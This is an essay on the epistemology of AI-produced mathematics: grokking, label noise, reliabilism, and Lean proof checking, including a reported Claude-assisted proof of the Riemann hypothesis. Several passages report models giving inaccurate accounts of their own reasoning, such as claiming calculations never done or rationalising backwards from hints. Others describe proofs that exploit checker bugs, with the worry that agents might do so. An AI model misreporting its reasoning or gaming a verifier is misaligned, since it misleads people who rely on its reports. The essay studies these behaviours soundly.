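Anthropic's researchers also asked Haiku how it had worked out 36 + 59. It answered that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. But when the researchers traced how Haiku produced 95 in that conversation, they found the same features as before, including those for the sum's rough size and last digit.

Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but separately had to develop its own internal way of calculating them. This would explain the false description without assuming that the model was trying to deceive anyone.

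The description is still a good argument that 36 + 59 = 95, since anyone who follows the steps can see that the answer is right. It fails only as an account of how the model got this answer. When a pupil adds on paper, "How did you get that?" and "Why is that correct?" usually have the same answer, but here they do not.

The difference matters to anyone who wants to prove that the model's answers are correct. Someone who trusted the description would prove that the carrying method works for numbers of any length, and might conclude that Haiku can add forty-digit numbers. The proof would be sound, but Haiku did not use that method. The proof for the two paths doesn't guarantee correct answers for numbers of any length, because it depends on how precise the estimate is.

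The steps a model writes out before it answers are not always the ones it used to reach the answer. Anthropic found that when Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, it used the intermediate step it wrote down, the square root of 64. When asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers could find no trace of it. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to produce steps that would lead to that answer. So researchers need to test whether the answer depends on the written steps, for example by changing a step and seeing whether the answer changes.

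### Whether knowing requires access to the method

One objection to crediting Haiku with knowledge is that it cannot correctly say how it got the answer. Some philosophers think that a belief counts as knowledge only if the believer can identify, by reflection, what justifies it. Suppose correct answers to sums started coming to a person's mind, and the person had no idea why and had never checked any of them. On this view, the person would not know the sums, however reliable the answers were, because it would be irresponsible to rely on them without some reason to trust them.

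Reliabilists hold that a belief can be knowledge if a sufficiently reliable process produced it, even if the believer cannot describe that process. This view fits much ordinary knowledge. People recognise faces without being able to say how and, as in the Lincoln example, can know a date after forgetting where they read it. Requiring an accurate description of the process would rule out nearly all such knowledge.

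A more plausible version of the access view requires a good reason but not an account of the mechanism. Haiku can produce such a reason, since the carrying argument is valid. But philosophers usually also require that the belief be based on the reason, and Haiku produced the argument only after giving its answer. A model that carried out the steps first, and whose answer depended on them, would come closer to meeting this requirement. A track record can also provide a reason. The person in the example could check several hundred answers and then trust the next one without learning where they came from.

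The reliabilist view seems right about luck. If Haiku's estimate is always close enough for sums in some range and its last digits are always right, its answers there are not accidents, even if it then explains them falsely. Reliability may still not be enough for knowledge, as with the mother who reliably infers scurvy from yellow eyes, and on either view a model without beliefs knows nothing. The person who reads its answer does have beliefs, and can learn the sum from a reliable model if they have good reason to trust it.

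Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, distinguish three grades of understanding, each based on a kind of internal organisation. A model has conceptual understanding when one internal feature connects many appearances of the same thing. It has state-of-the-world understanding when it connects features to represent facts that could have been otherwise, such as which sport Michael Jordan plays. It has principled understanding when a compact circuit replaces a collection of memorised facts.

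Haiku's feature for the endings 6 and 9 is a reasonable candidate for the first grade, because it is active in citations, astronomical tables and columns of costs as well as in plain sums. The second grade does not cover sums, because their answers could not have been otherwise. The clearest candidate for the third grade is a small network that moves from memorising modular sums to calculating them. Haiku is a mixed case, because it combines a memorised table of endings with an estimate that applies to many numbers.

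Beckmann and Queloz argue that such mixtures are normal in language models and affect how far people should trust them. In their view, it is more useful to ask which mechanisms a model uses for a given task than what it can do at its best. But a high grade of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for avoiding luck. Answers read from a complete table of sums are not lucky, even though the table contains no general principle. A model with a general method for carrying can still get a digit wrong because its estimate fell on the wrong side of a whole number.

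## Explain how the network came to have a correct algorithm

A proof can show that an algorithm is correct, and interventions can show that a network runs it. Neither explains why the network has that algorithm rather than one of the many that give wrong sums. Hartry Field's reliability challenge is, similarly, to explain why people's mathematical beliefs match the facts so well. Balaguer quotes Field's comparison with someone whose beliefs about daily events in a remote village in Nepal are nearly all true, although nothing connects this person with the village.

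The challenge does not require anyone to have the explanation already. As Clarke-Doane points out, people were presumably justified in trusting their eyes long before anyone could explain why eyesight is reliable. It would be worse if an explanation seemed impossible even in principle.

The philosopher Joshua Schechter distinguishes how a mechanism for forming beliefs works such that it is reliable from how people came to have a reliable mechanism. For a network that adds modulo 113, the correctness proof and the interventions explain how the algorithm works and why it is reliable. How the network came to have it still needs explaining, because training might have produced a correct algorithm by luck.

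### The course of training

The labels came from a program that adds correctly, and training adjusted the weights to bring the network's answers closer to those labels. This explains why the network is right about the pairs it trained on. But Nanda and colleagues trained the network on only about 3,830 of the 12,769 pairs. Each of the other 8,939 pairs has 113 possible answers, so 113⁸⁹³⁹ complete tables of answers agree with the training labels, and only one of them is the addition table.

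In this network, weight decay favoured addition. It adds a penalty to the loss proportional to the sum of the squared weights, so training favours small weights as well as correct answers. Nanda and colleagues found that their networks never generalised without weight decay or some similar pressure.

They measured two things throughout the network's training. One was its loss when they kept only the five frequencies the finished network relied on. The other was its loss on the training pairs when they removed those five. Removing them should do little harm to a stored table but ruin the Clock.

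| Phase | Rounds of training | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | The network learned the training labels without using the five frequencies |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Removing the five frequencies did more and more harm, and the weights shrank, but answers to unseen pairs stayed bad |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | The weights shrank sharply, the stored answers faded, and answers to unseen pairs suddenly became right |

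The network had been building the correct method for thousands of rounds, although its improvement on unseen pairs looked sudden. Until the cleanup, the stored answers were still strong enough to spoil its results on those pairs.

### Why the general method won

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) explains why weight decay favours the general method. The paper calls a circuit efficient if it can produce high scores with small weights.

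As a simple example, suppose a general circuit adds 2x to the right answer's score and a stored table adds y, where x and y are weights. To reach a score of 10, the general circuit alone needs x = 5, with a penalty of 25, and the table alone needs y = 10, with a penalty of 100. The lowest penalty is 20, which comes from using both, with x = 4 and y = 2. On an unseen pair, the table may add 2 to a wrong answer's score, but the general circuit adds 8 to the right one's, so the network answers correctly.

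A table becomes less efficient as the training set grows, because it has to store another entry for every new pair, while a general method handles new pairs unchanged. Varma and colleagues confirmed this by measuring weights. With more examples, networks trained on random labels, which they could only memorise, needed larger weights to reach the same scores, but networks that had learned the general method did not.

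If this is right, there should be a critical training-set size below which the table is more efficient than the algorithm. To test this, Varma and colleagues took a network that had learned to add from the full set of pairs and continued training it on a small part of that set. When the part was small enough, accuracy on the other pairs fell almost to zero, however strong the weight decay was. The network lost a correct method even though it had only ever received correct labels. They also trained 200 networks, each on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, which is close to the critical size. At least six clearly ended with middling accuracy, as one would expect if the two circuits were about equally strong.

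They admit that the account is incomplete, because other researchers have seen the same delayed generalisation without weight decay. They suspect that the training method itself has a similar effect.

### Removing the delay

Memorisation does not have to come first. Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, changed the network's design so that it rescales its main activations to a fixed overall length at each stage. The network can then use the direction of a pattern of activity but not its size. Yildirim also limited how large the final scores could become.

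Networks of a standard design, trained on 30% of the pairs modulo 113, took an average of 54,160 rounds to generalise. The modified networks took 2,480 rounds without weight decay, and their accuracy on seen and unseen pairs rose together. All ten runs of each design reached 100% accuracy. Keeping only the five strongest frequencies preserved more than 99% of the accuracy, so the modified networks seem to have found the same kind of solution sooner. In a separate experiment, giving all inputs equal attention also removed the delay in generalising.

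The modified design failed when the task was to combine two rearrangements of five objects, where the result depends on which rearrangement comes first. In all 20 runs it learned the training examples but stayed near chance on the rest, while 16 of 20 runs with standard designs succeeded. Yildirim suggests that a fixed length suits a method based on circles, and that this task needs a different kind of structure.

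Weight decay is only one way to favour a general method. More broadly, a network's design and training make some solutions easier to reach than others, and for modular addition the easy ones are correct. The random starting weights can affect which frequencies a network ends up with, but ten successes in ten runs suggest that they matter little to whether it learns to add. However, Yildirim chose the design already knowing that networks add with circles, and nobody could count on such a fit between design and task if the task were unfamiliar.

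### Change the labels

Suppose every label is 1 too high, so that the label for 36 + 59 is 96. If a network has a separate set of weights for each output, we can take the starting weights of one that learned to add and move each output's weights to the next output up, with the last moving to the first. When we train this network on the false labels, every step matches the original training with the outputs shifted by one, so the finished network gives answers that are all 1 higher. Both arrangements of the random starting weights were equally likely, so training is exactly as likely to produce the false rule from false labels as the true rule from true ones.

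Language models trained on text lack this neat symmetry, but experiments give a similar result. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov then compared the probability the models gave to the correct solution with the total probability they gave to all the wrong ones that the error-making program could have produced. A model with no preference would give the correct solution a probability of 50%.

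With random errors, a model with 86 million weights gave the correct solution 59.0%. When the errors all followed one false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c, it gave the correct solution 48.8%. Krestnikov attributes the small shortfall from 50% to the false solutions being shorter. When the false rule was more common than the true one, the model followed the false rule. At four false solutions to one true one, the smallest model preferred the false solution in 90% of comparisons. The one exception was a rule that changed only the first multiplication in each problem, where the correct solution still got 55.6%. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this exception.

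Random errors do less damage because no simple rule fits them. In *To grok or not to grok* (2023), Doshi, Das and colleagues trained networks to do modular addition on half of all possible pairs of numbers, and gave 35% of these pairs random labels. Without weight decay, a network memorised the wrong labels and still answered nearly all the unseen pairs correctly. With enough weight decay, it gave the true sums even for the mislabelled pairs. Its accuracy against the training labels therefore fell to about 65%, while its accuracy on unseen pairs was 100%.

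Such a network could answer 95 to 36 + 59 even if the only label it had ever received for that sum was 12, because its answer would depend on the pattern in thousands of other labels. This is unlike ordinary testimony, in which someone who learns a fact from one witness would have believed something else if that witness had said something else.

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, went further and made 80% of the labels wrong. With p = 113 and half of all pairs used for training, about 1,280 labels are correct and 5,110 are wrong. But the wrong labels are spread over 112 possible errors, so only about 46 are off by any particular amount, and addition is still by far the most common pattern.

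Memorising wrong labels made the network's answers much less accurate. When Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each hidden unit, the network answered nearly all unseen pairs correctly. A network can therefore contain a correct method without meeting the implementation condition, because its other activity changes the answers.

In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), a model that had learned to add numbers of up to ten digits trained on its own answers for longer numbers. Its mistakes did more harm than random errors in labels of similar accuracy. Anyone who relies on labels therefore needs to know how they were produced, as well as what share of them is right.

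### What the arithmetical fact explains

Evolution seems to offer a more direct link between belief and arithmetic. According to the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, evolution gave people the belief that 2 + 3 = 5 because anyone who thought the answer was 4 would have died. He says this is because the answer is 5, so on this view the fact explains the belief without causing it.

Clarke-Doane calls this debatable, and suggests in *Debunking Arguments* that mathematics can seem safer than morality from such challenges because people confuse truths of arithmetic with truths of logic. Suppose two lions enter a cave and then three others follow. A person who thinks that makes four walks in after four have left, and the fifth lion kills them. To explain this death, we need the fifth lion and a truth about lions: if exactly two went in, and then exactly three different ones, there were a first,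 second, third, fourth and fifth, all different, and no more. Logicians can write this using only "there is", "not", "and" and "is the same as", without mentioning numbers, so the explanation does not seem to need an abstract object called 5.

In a network's training, the true sum has even less to do with the penalty for a wrong answer. An output of 96 for 36 + 59 raised the loss because the label was 95. If the label had been 96, an output of 95 would have raised the loss. Training had nothing like the fifth lion to penalize a network whose labels were wrong.

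Arithmetic helps explain why training on some pairs led to correct answers on the others. In modular addition, raising a by 1 and lowering b by 1 leaves the answer unchanged. Because of this regularity, a few waves can produce the whole table. If someone had filled the table at random, there would almost certainly be no shortcut, and the network could only memorise its examples. But a table in which every answer is 1 too high has the same regularity. So although the regularity explains why the network learned a general rule, we need the labels to explain why that rule was addition.

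### Back to the programmer

The labels were right because someone wrote a program that adds and ran it on hardware that adds. The programmers and engineers had learned arithmetic from other people, in a chain going back to people who counted things and worked out general rules. This may seem to explain one reliable adder only by assuming another.

This chain eventually reaches people who did not learn their arithmetic from anyone, and Field's challenge applies to them. Their reliability still needs an explanation, but the network's reliability raises no further problem. Similarly, we can explain why a copy of a map is accurate by describing how someone copied it, even if we know little about how the original surveyors worked.

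The explanation uses arithmetic throughout, starting with the claim that the labels were correct, and so does the correctness proof. Field allows this in his challenge because he grants that standard mathematics is true. The explanation would be viciously circular only if someone offered the network's history to a person who doubted arithmetic, as independent evidence that 36 + 59 = 95.

The explanation also avoids circularity, because researchers can name several things that would make a network fail, such as too few examples, labels that follow a false rule, or a design that does not suit the task, and they have tested all of these. By contrast, someone who assumes that a crystal ball is accurate can "explain" its success by saying that its answers match the facts, but cannot say what would make it fail.

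### If every consistent theory is true

Balaguer offers an explanation of why the people at the start of the chain were right. His "full-blooded platonism" is the view that every mathematical object that could exist does exist. He argues that people can usually tell whether a mathematical theory is consistent, and that they generally accept only consistent ones. Since all possible mathematical objects exist on his view, every consistent theory about them is true of some of them. So the theories people accept are generally true, even though nobody has any contact with the objects.

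Balaguer applies this to the Nepalese village. If every possible Nepalese village existed, a person could have true beliefs about one just by imagining it consistently. Not every possible village exists in Nepal, but on his view every possible mathematical object does exist.

Field accepted in 2005 that views of this kind solve the problem and seem to give "an intelligible explanation" of mathematical knowledge. Clarke-Doane is less sure that these views have an advantage over standard platonism. If every consistent theory is true, people could not easily have gone wrong by choosing a different one. But standard platonists may be able to say that people's basic mathematical beliefs are safe too, if evolution made them inevitable.

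Even if Balaguer is right, his view does not make every answer to a sum correct. The network whose answers are all 1 too high carries out a consistent operation, which ordinary mathematics already includes. In this operation 112 acts as 0, since combining it with any number leaves that number unchanged. But 96 is still the wrong answer to 36 + 59, because the person asking means "+" in the usual sense.

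Adding "36 + 59 = 96" to the standard axioms produces a contradiction, so even on Balaguer's view the enlarged theory is not true of anything. People have to calculate correctly to keep their beliefs about sums consistent with the axioms. His view may explain why the axioms are true of something, but people still need a method of adding whose answers follow from them.

### A network made by chance

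A network filled with random weights could, by an enormous coincidence, have exactly the same weights as a trained network that adds perfectly modulo 113. No label or programmer would have influenced its random weights. The two networks would give the same answers and respond to every intervention in the same way, so if one meets the implementation condition, the other does too.

A reliabilist can treat them alike. On this view, if a network can know anything, its knowledge depends on whether the process behind its answers is reliable, and here the processes are identical. Biology gives this view some support. The first animal with a particular improvement in its eyes got it through a chance mutation, before natural selection could favour it. It is hard to believe that this animal knew less about what was in front of it than its descendants with the same eyes did.

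Someone who thinks origins matter will reply that nothing explains why the random weights match arithmetic. Schechter's first question has an answer for this network, but his second does not. Goldman's lava example suggests that history can matter even when it makes no difference inside the believer. On this view, only the trained network's answers could be knowledge.

Safety does not settle the dispute, because whether the method is safe depends on how we describe it. Using these particular weights could not easily have given a wrong sum, but using whatever weights chance provides almost certainly would have. This is the same generality problem that arose with the one working thermometer in the box.

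An engineer could give the random network a suitable history by checking all its answers and keeping it because they were right. Its accuracy would then explain why people use it. Someone who cares about origins might now say that it has knowledge, although its weights have not changed. That seems odd if the question is whether the network's answers are lucky, and the reliabilist has the better case on that question. The weights were lucky, like the entries in the table that someone filled in correctly by spinning a wheel, but it is not luck that the weights produce 95.

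The origin still matters to anyone who relies on the network. A user who learns only that its weights are random should stop trusting it, because nearly all random networks give wrong sums, but a user who has also seen a proof that these weights always give the right sum can keep using it.

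## Use a machine-checked proof when no algorithm can be inspected

Unlike addition, research mathematics has no procedure that always works. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every statement of arithmetic, whether it is true. A model that answers such questions cannot be running an algorithm that is correct on all of them, so we can tell without inspecting its activations that it fails the first clause of the implementation condition.

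A smaller range does not help much. Suppose a model outputs that the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, is true. If the range contains only this question, "always output true" may be a correct algorithm, as "always output 95" was for the frozen calculator. Alternatively, a program could go through all possible proofs in order of length until it found one that proved the hypothesis. It would never give a wrong answer, but it would run forever if no proof existed. It would also be far too slow to use, since an alphabet of 50 symbols allows about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ texts of 1,000 symbols.

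Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. If someone writes out every step, an algorithm can always decide whether each step follows the rules. The implementation condition can therefore apply to the checking program, even if nobody understands how the model found the proof.

### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is a program that checks formally written proofs down to the basic rules of logic. Lean is the most popular one among mathematicians, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). Its shared library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems that new proofs can use.

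A small part of the program, called the kernel, checks every proof and accepts a step only if a stated rule allows it. A very simple kernel might have two rules for addition. Any number plus 0 is that number, and adding the successor of a number (the next number up) gives the successor of the sum you get by adding the number itself. With these rules and permission to replace equals by equals, a proof that 2 + 2 = 4 takes three steps.

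1. 2 + 0 is 2, by the first rule.
2. 2 + 1 is the successor of 2 + 0, by the second rule. By step 1, that is the successor of 2, which is 3.
3. 2 + 2 is the successor of 2 + 1, by the second rule. By step 2, that is the successor of 3, which is 4.

If step 2 gave 4 instead of 3, no rule would allow it and the kernel would reject the proof. Lean's real rules are more elaborate, but its kernel checks proofs in the same way. The rest of the program, or a language model, can propose any step, because nothing counts as a theorem until the kernel accepts its proof.

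A rejection shows only that this proof fails, and the statement may still be true. But a working kernel never accepts a bad proof, so if the kernel works, an accepted theorem is not true by luck, even if the model found the proof by guessing.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that all zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line in the complex plane, apart from some well-understood "trivial" ones. If it is true, it gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

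On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean code and came with a four-page note but no paper (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). It also covered the generalised hypothesis for a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.

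The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof was correct. They had checked four things:

1. The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people had compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
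4. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accept the exported proof.

The first check was easier because the statement was already in Mathlib. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had reported it more than a year earlier, so nobody could have adjusted the statement's wording to suit this proof.

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a much shorter version. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein checked both versions, and *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives the results.

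| | Original | Compact version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | About 17 million | About 76,000 |
| Files that compiled | All 175,187 | All 794 |
| Axioms used | Lean's three standard ones | The same three |
| Kernels that accepted it in Rubinstein's checks | 2 | 6 |

The compact version is a rewrite of the same argument, so it is not an independent proof. But if the original had relied on a fault in a kernel, the step that did so would have had to remain in the compact version, and it would be easier to find in 76,000 lines than in 17 million.

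Nobody could reasonably trust a proof this long without a machine to check it. If each line independently has a one-in-a-million chance of containing a mistake, the chance that 17 million lines contain no mistake is about 1 in 24 million.

### Papers with and without code

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by one of its models. About 45% came with Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Xena. OpenAI later withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

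Lean would have rejected any step that depended on the wrong sign, if the code covered that step. In an ordinary paper, someone has to notice the mistake, as Voevodsky did years after publishing his flawed lemma. The three withdrawals reflect only the errors that people have found, so the other papers without code may also contain errors.

Code can also accompany a paper without proving its main result. Xena reports that for about 38 of 290 theorems with code, the code does not state the main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with checked code could easily have thought it did.

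### What the symbols mean

A kernel checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. This statement is false, though it looks right, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as well-formed.

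People would notice that mistake when every attempt to prove the statement failed. A misstatement that happens to be true is more dangerous. If someone formalised a conjecture about even numbers but mistakenly required the numbers to be odd as well, the statement would be easy to prove, because no number meets both conditions. The kernel would accept the proof, but the original conjecture would still be unproved.

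Some statements rely on so many definitions that they take a lot of work to read. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, has a machine-checked proof by the company Axiom. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. According to the post, the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. This makes sense for a complete list, because leaving out one group would make the theorem false, and a false theorem should have no proof. A proof is much weaker evidence that a statement is right when errors in the statement could make it easier to prove.

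The axioms need checking too. Someone could add the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and then "prove" it in one step. Listing every axiom a theorem depends on would reveal this, which is why Rubinstein's result about the three standard axioms matters. One of them is a form of the axiom of choice, which most mathematicians accept but some avoid.

### When the checker is wrong

In July 2026 Lean's kernel accepted a false proof, Ramana Kumar's AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. According to the conjecture, if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even, and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. From 6, for example, the sequence runs 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The proof Kumar published exploited a missing check in the kernel, as de Moura (2026), who created Lean, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*.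 The same bug allowed a proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows.

The false proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, because of a different bug. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. He compared rechecking stored proofs to towing a spare car that also fails to start. Two days later, de Moura reported that a search with an OpenAI model had found several other mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. So independent checkers are useful, but less so than they would be if they always missed bad proofs independently. In that case, two checkers that each missed one bad proof in a thousand would both miss only one in a million. That calculation fails when a person or model designs a proof to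 get past both.

Bugs like this led Joachim Breitner to build con-leche, a checker with its own correctness proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes a worry that AI agents might exploit a bug instead of finding a real proof, but had not seen an agent try this unless asked. The correctness proof shows that con-leche's checking algorithm never accepts a false proof if set theory is consistent. Con-leche was among the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof.

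The correctness proof covers the algorithm, but a computer runs a compiled version of it. De Moura (2026) points out in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the compiler or other supporting software could still contain bugs. To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language and used a verification tool to prove that the translation follows the same algorithm. The computer's chips could still be faulty. Trusting the result therefore means accepting that a physical system implements a correct algorithm, which is the same kind of claim researchers test in neural networks.

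The claim is easier to support for a checker than for a network. Engineers decided in advance which electrical states would stand for which symbols, so nobody has to search for an alignment map afterwards or worry that the map, rather than the machine, accounts for the match. People can also repeat the check on different machines, which makes a random hardware fault an unlikely explanation of the result.

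### Proof or experiment

Philosophers argued about relying on computers for proofs decades before language models existed. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof of the four-colour theorem, which is that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. They supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest such map. They showed that it must contain at least one arrangement of regions from a certain list, but also that it could not contain any of them. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (Duede and Davey, 2024) reports that the list had 1,834 entries, and checking them took more than a month of computer time.

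Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that this proof had brought experiments into mathematics. According to *Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017), he held that a traditional proof convinces mathematicians, that people can survey it, and that it can be written in a formal language. No person could survey the computer's work, so confidence in the theorem depended on evidence that the computer was reliable. Tymoczko concluded that the theorem was the first in mathematics that people knew a posteriori, or from experience.

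Paul Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. He argued that a proof nobody can follow is still a proof in the ordinary sense, and that worries about mistakes are worries about whether the proof is correct. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker agreed that computation involves empirical evidence but denied that this was new, since a person who calculates by hand also relies on such evidence. Dag Prawitz accepted that people know a theorem proved by computer only a posteriori, but thought a computer's report could deserve more trust than a human's.

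Tyler Burge defended the opposite view in 1998. He argued that a mathematician who remembers proving a lemma can use it without first testing how reliable their memory is, because the lemma rests on the earlier reasoning, which memory preserves, and not on a premise about the brain. He held that this entitlement is a priori, meaning that its force does not depend on experience, although evidence of a bad memory could take it away. On his view, a computer that carries out reasoning its users understand can play the same role as memory, but a thermometer cannot because trusting it requires more than reasoning.

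Duede and Davey accept Burge's argument for the four-colour program but not for neural networks. Suppose a network judges whether graphs can be coloured with four colours, and has never been wrong in tests. Its record is good evidence, but nobody knows what algorithm it runs, so its users cannot treat its work as an extension of their own reasoning. If researchers had shown that it ran a known, correct algorithm, this objection would be much weaker. Duede and Davey argue that a transparent proof checker solves the problem because people can understand what it does at each step, and so can know a theorem it has checked a priori even if they understand neither the model nor the proof.

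The Collatz bug makes Burge's entitlement harder to apply to Lean, because it lasts only while users have no reason to doubt the machine, and after July 2026 they had one. Software updates, other checkers and repeated runs removed much of that doubt, but they did so by providing evidence about particular programs and computers. Burge could reply that removing a doubt is different from supplying a reason to believe the result. Someone who confirms that nobody has tampered with their notes still believes the lemma because of the reasoning in the notes. This seems a fair account of why they believe it, but Tymoczko was right that people need experience to find out whether the machine is working.

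Which of them is right makes little difference to epistemic luck, because a working checker rejects faulty proofs regardless of why the user trusts it.

### Who knows the theorem

The checker is the weakest candidate for knowing that the Riemann hypothesis is true. It compares symbols with rules, which doesn't require believing the theorem. Claude may have no beliefs either. If it does, a belief based on the kernel's check of the proof would be about as secure as a person's, but one based on a plausible, unchecked argument would be poorly supported, even if the final proof turned out to be good.

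The people who checked the proof have the best claim to knowing that the hypothesis is true, because they know that a correct proof exists. Others can learn this from them, as people learn most mathematics. Duede and Davey deny that someone gains mathematical knowledge by trusting a brilliant but incomprehensible mathematician, even one with a perfect record. This seems too strict as a claim about knowledge in general, since pupils learn theorems from teachers whose reasoning they could not follow.

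Knowing that the hypothesis is true is different from understanding why. Rubinstein's guide to the proof ran to 265 pages in late November and was still unfinished. It derived the hypothesis from 13 further claims stated in classical terms, but proved none of them outright. Someone could therefore be certain that every step was valid and still be unable to explain the argument to another mathematician.

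### From proof to truth

A proof that passes the kernel's checks still has to be connected with the numbers it is about. Benacerraf called this missing connection "the link between truth and proof".

A soundness theorem links proof to truth. If the axioms are true and the rules derive only true statements from true statements, then every step of a proof is true, including the last. In the small example, the two rules for addition are true of the numbers and replacing equals by equals preserves truth, so it is true that 2 + 2 = 4. For Lean, logicians interpret each formal expression as a set and show that the rules hold under this interpretation. The correctness proof of con-leche does the same.

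The objection is that a soundness theorem is itself mathematics. Benacerraf raised it against attempts to explain arithmetic through set theory, because the same questions then arise about sets. Con-leche is an example, since Lean's official kernel checked its correctness proof, which assumes that the set theory it uses is consistent. A cleverer proof could not avoid every such assumption, because Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent system with a listable set of axioms and enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

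For the Riemann hypothesis, however, the link requires only consistency. In 2002 Jeffrey Lagarias proved that the hypothesis is equivalent to a claim about whole numbers. The claim is that the divisors of every positive whole number n add up to at most H + eᴴ ln H, where H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. For n = 12, the divisors add up to 28 and the limit is about 28.32.

If the hypothesis were false, some number would break this limit, and a finite calculation would show it. Lean's rules are strong enough to reproduce that calculation and Lagarias's argument, so they would also allow a proof that the hypothesis is false, contradicting the existing proof. The hypothesis is therefore true if Lean's rules are consistent and the proof follows them, whether or not every axiom is true of some realm of sets.

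This argument also uses mathematics, as any argument about numbers must, but it assumes much less than the truth of set theory. It does need the rules to be consistent, because otherwise a working kernel could accept a proof that 36 + 59 = 96. Mathematicians have used comparable axioms for about a century without finding a contradiction, which is good empirical evidence that there is none.
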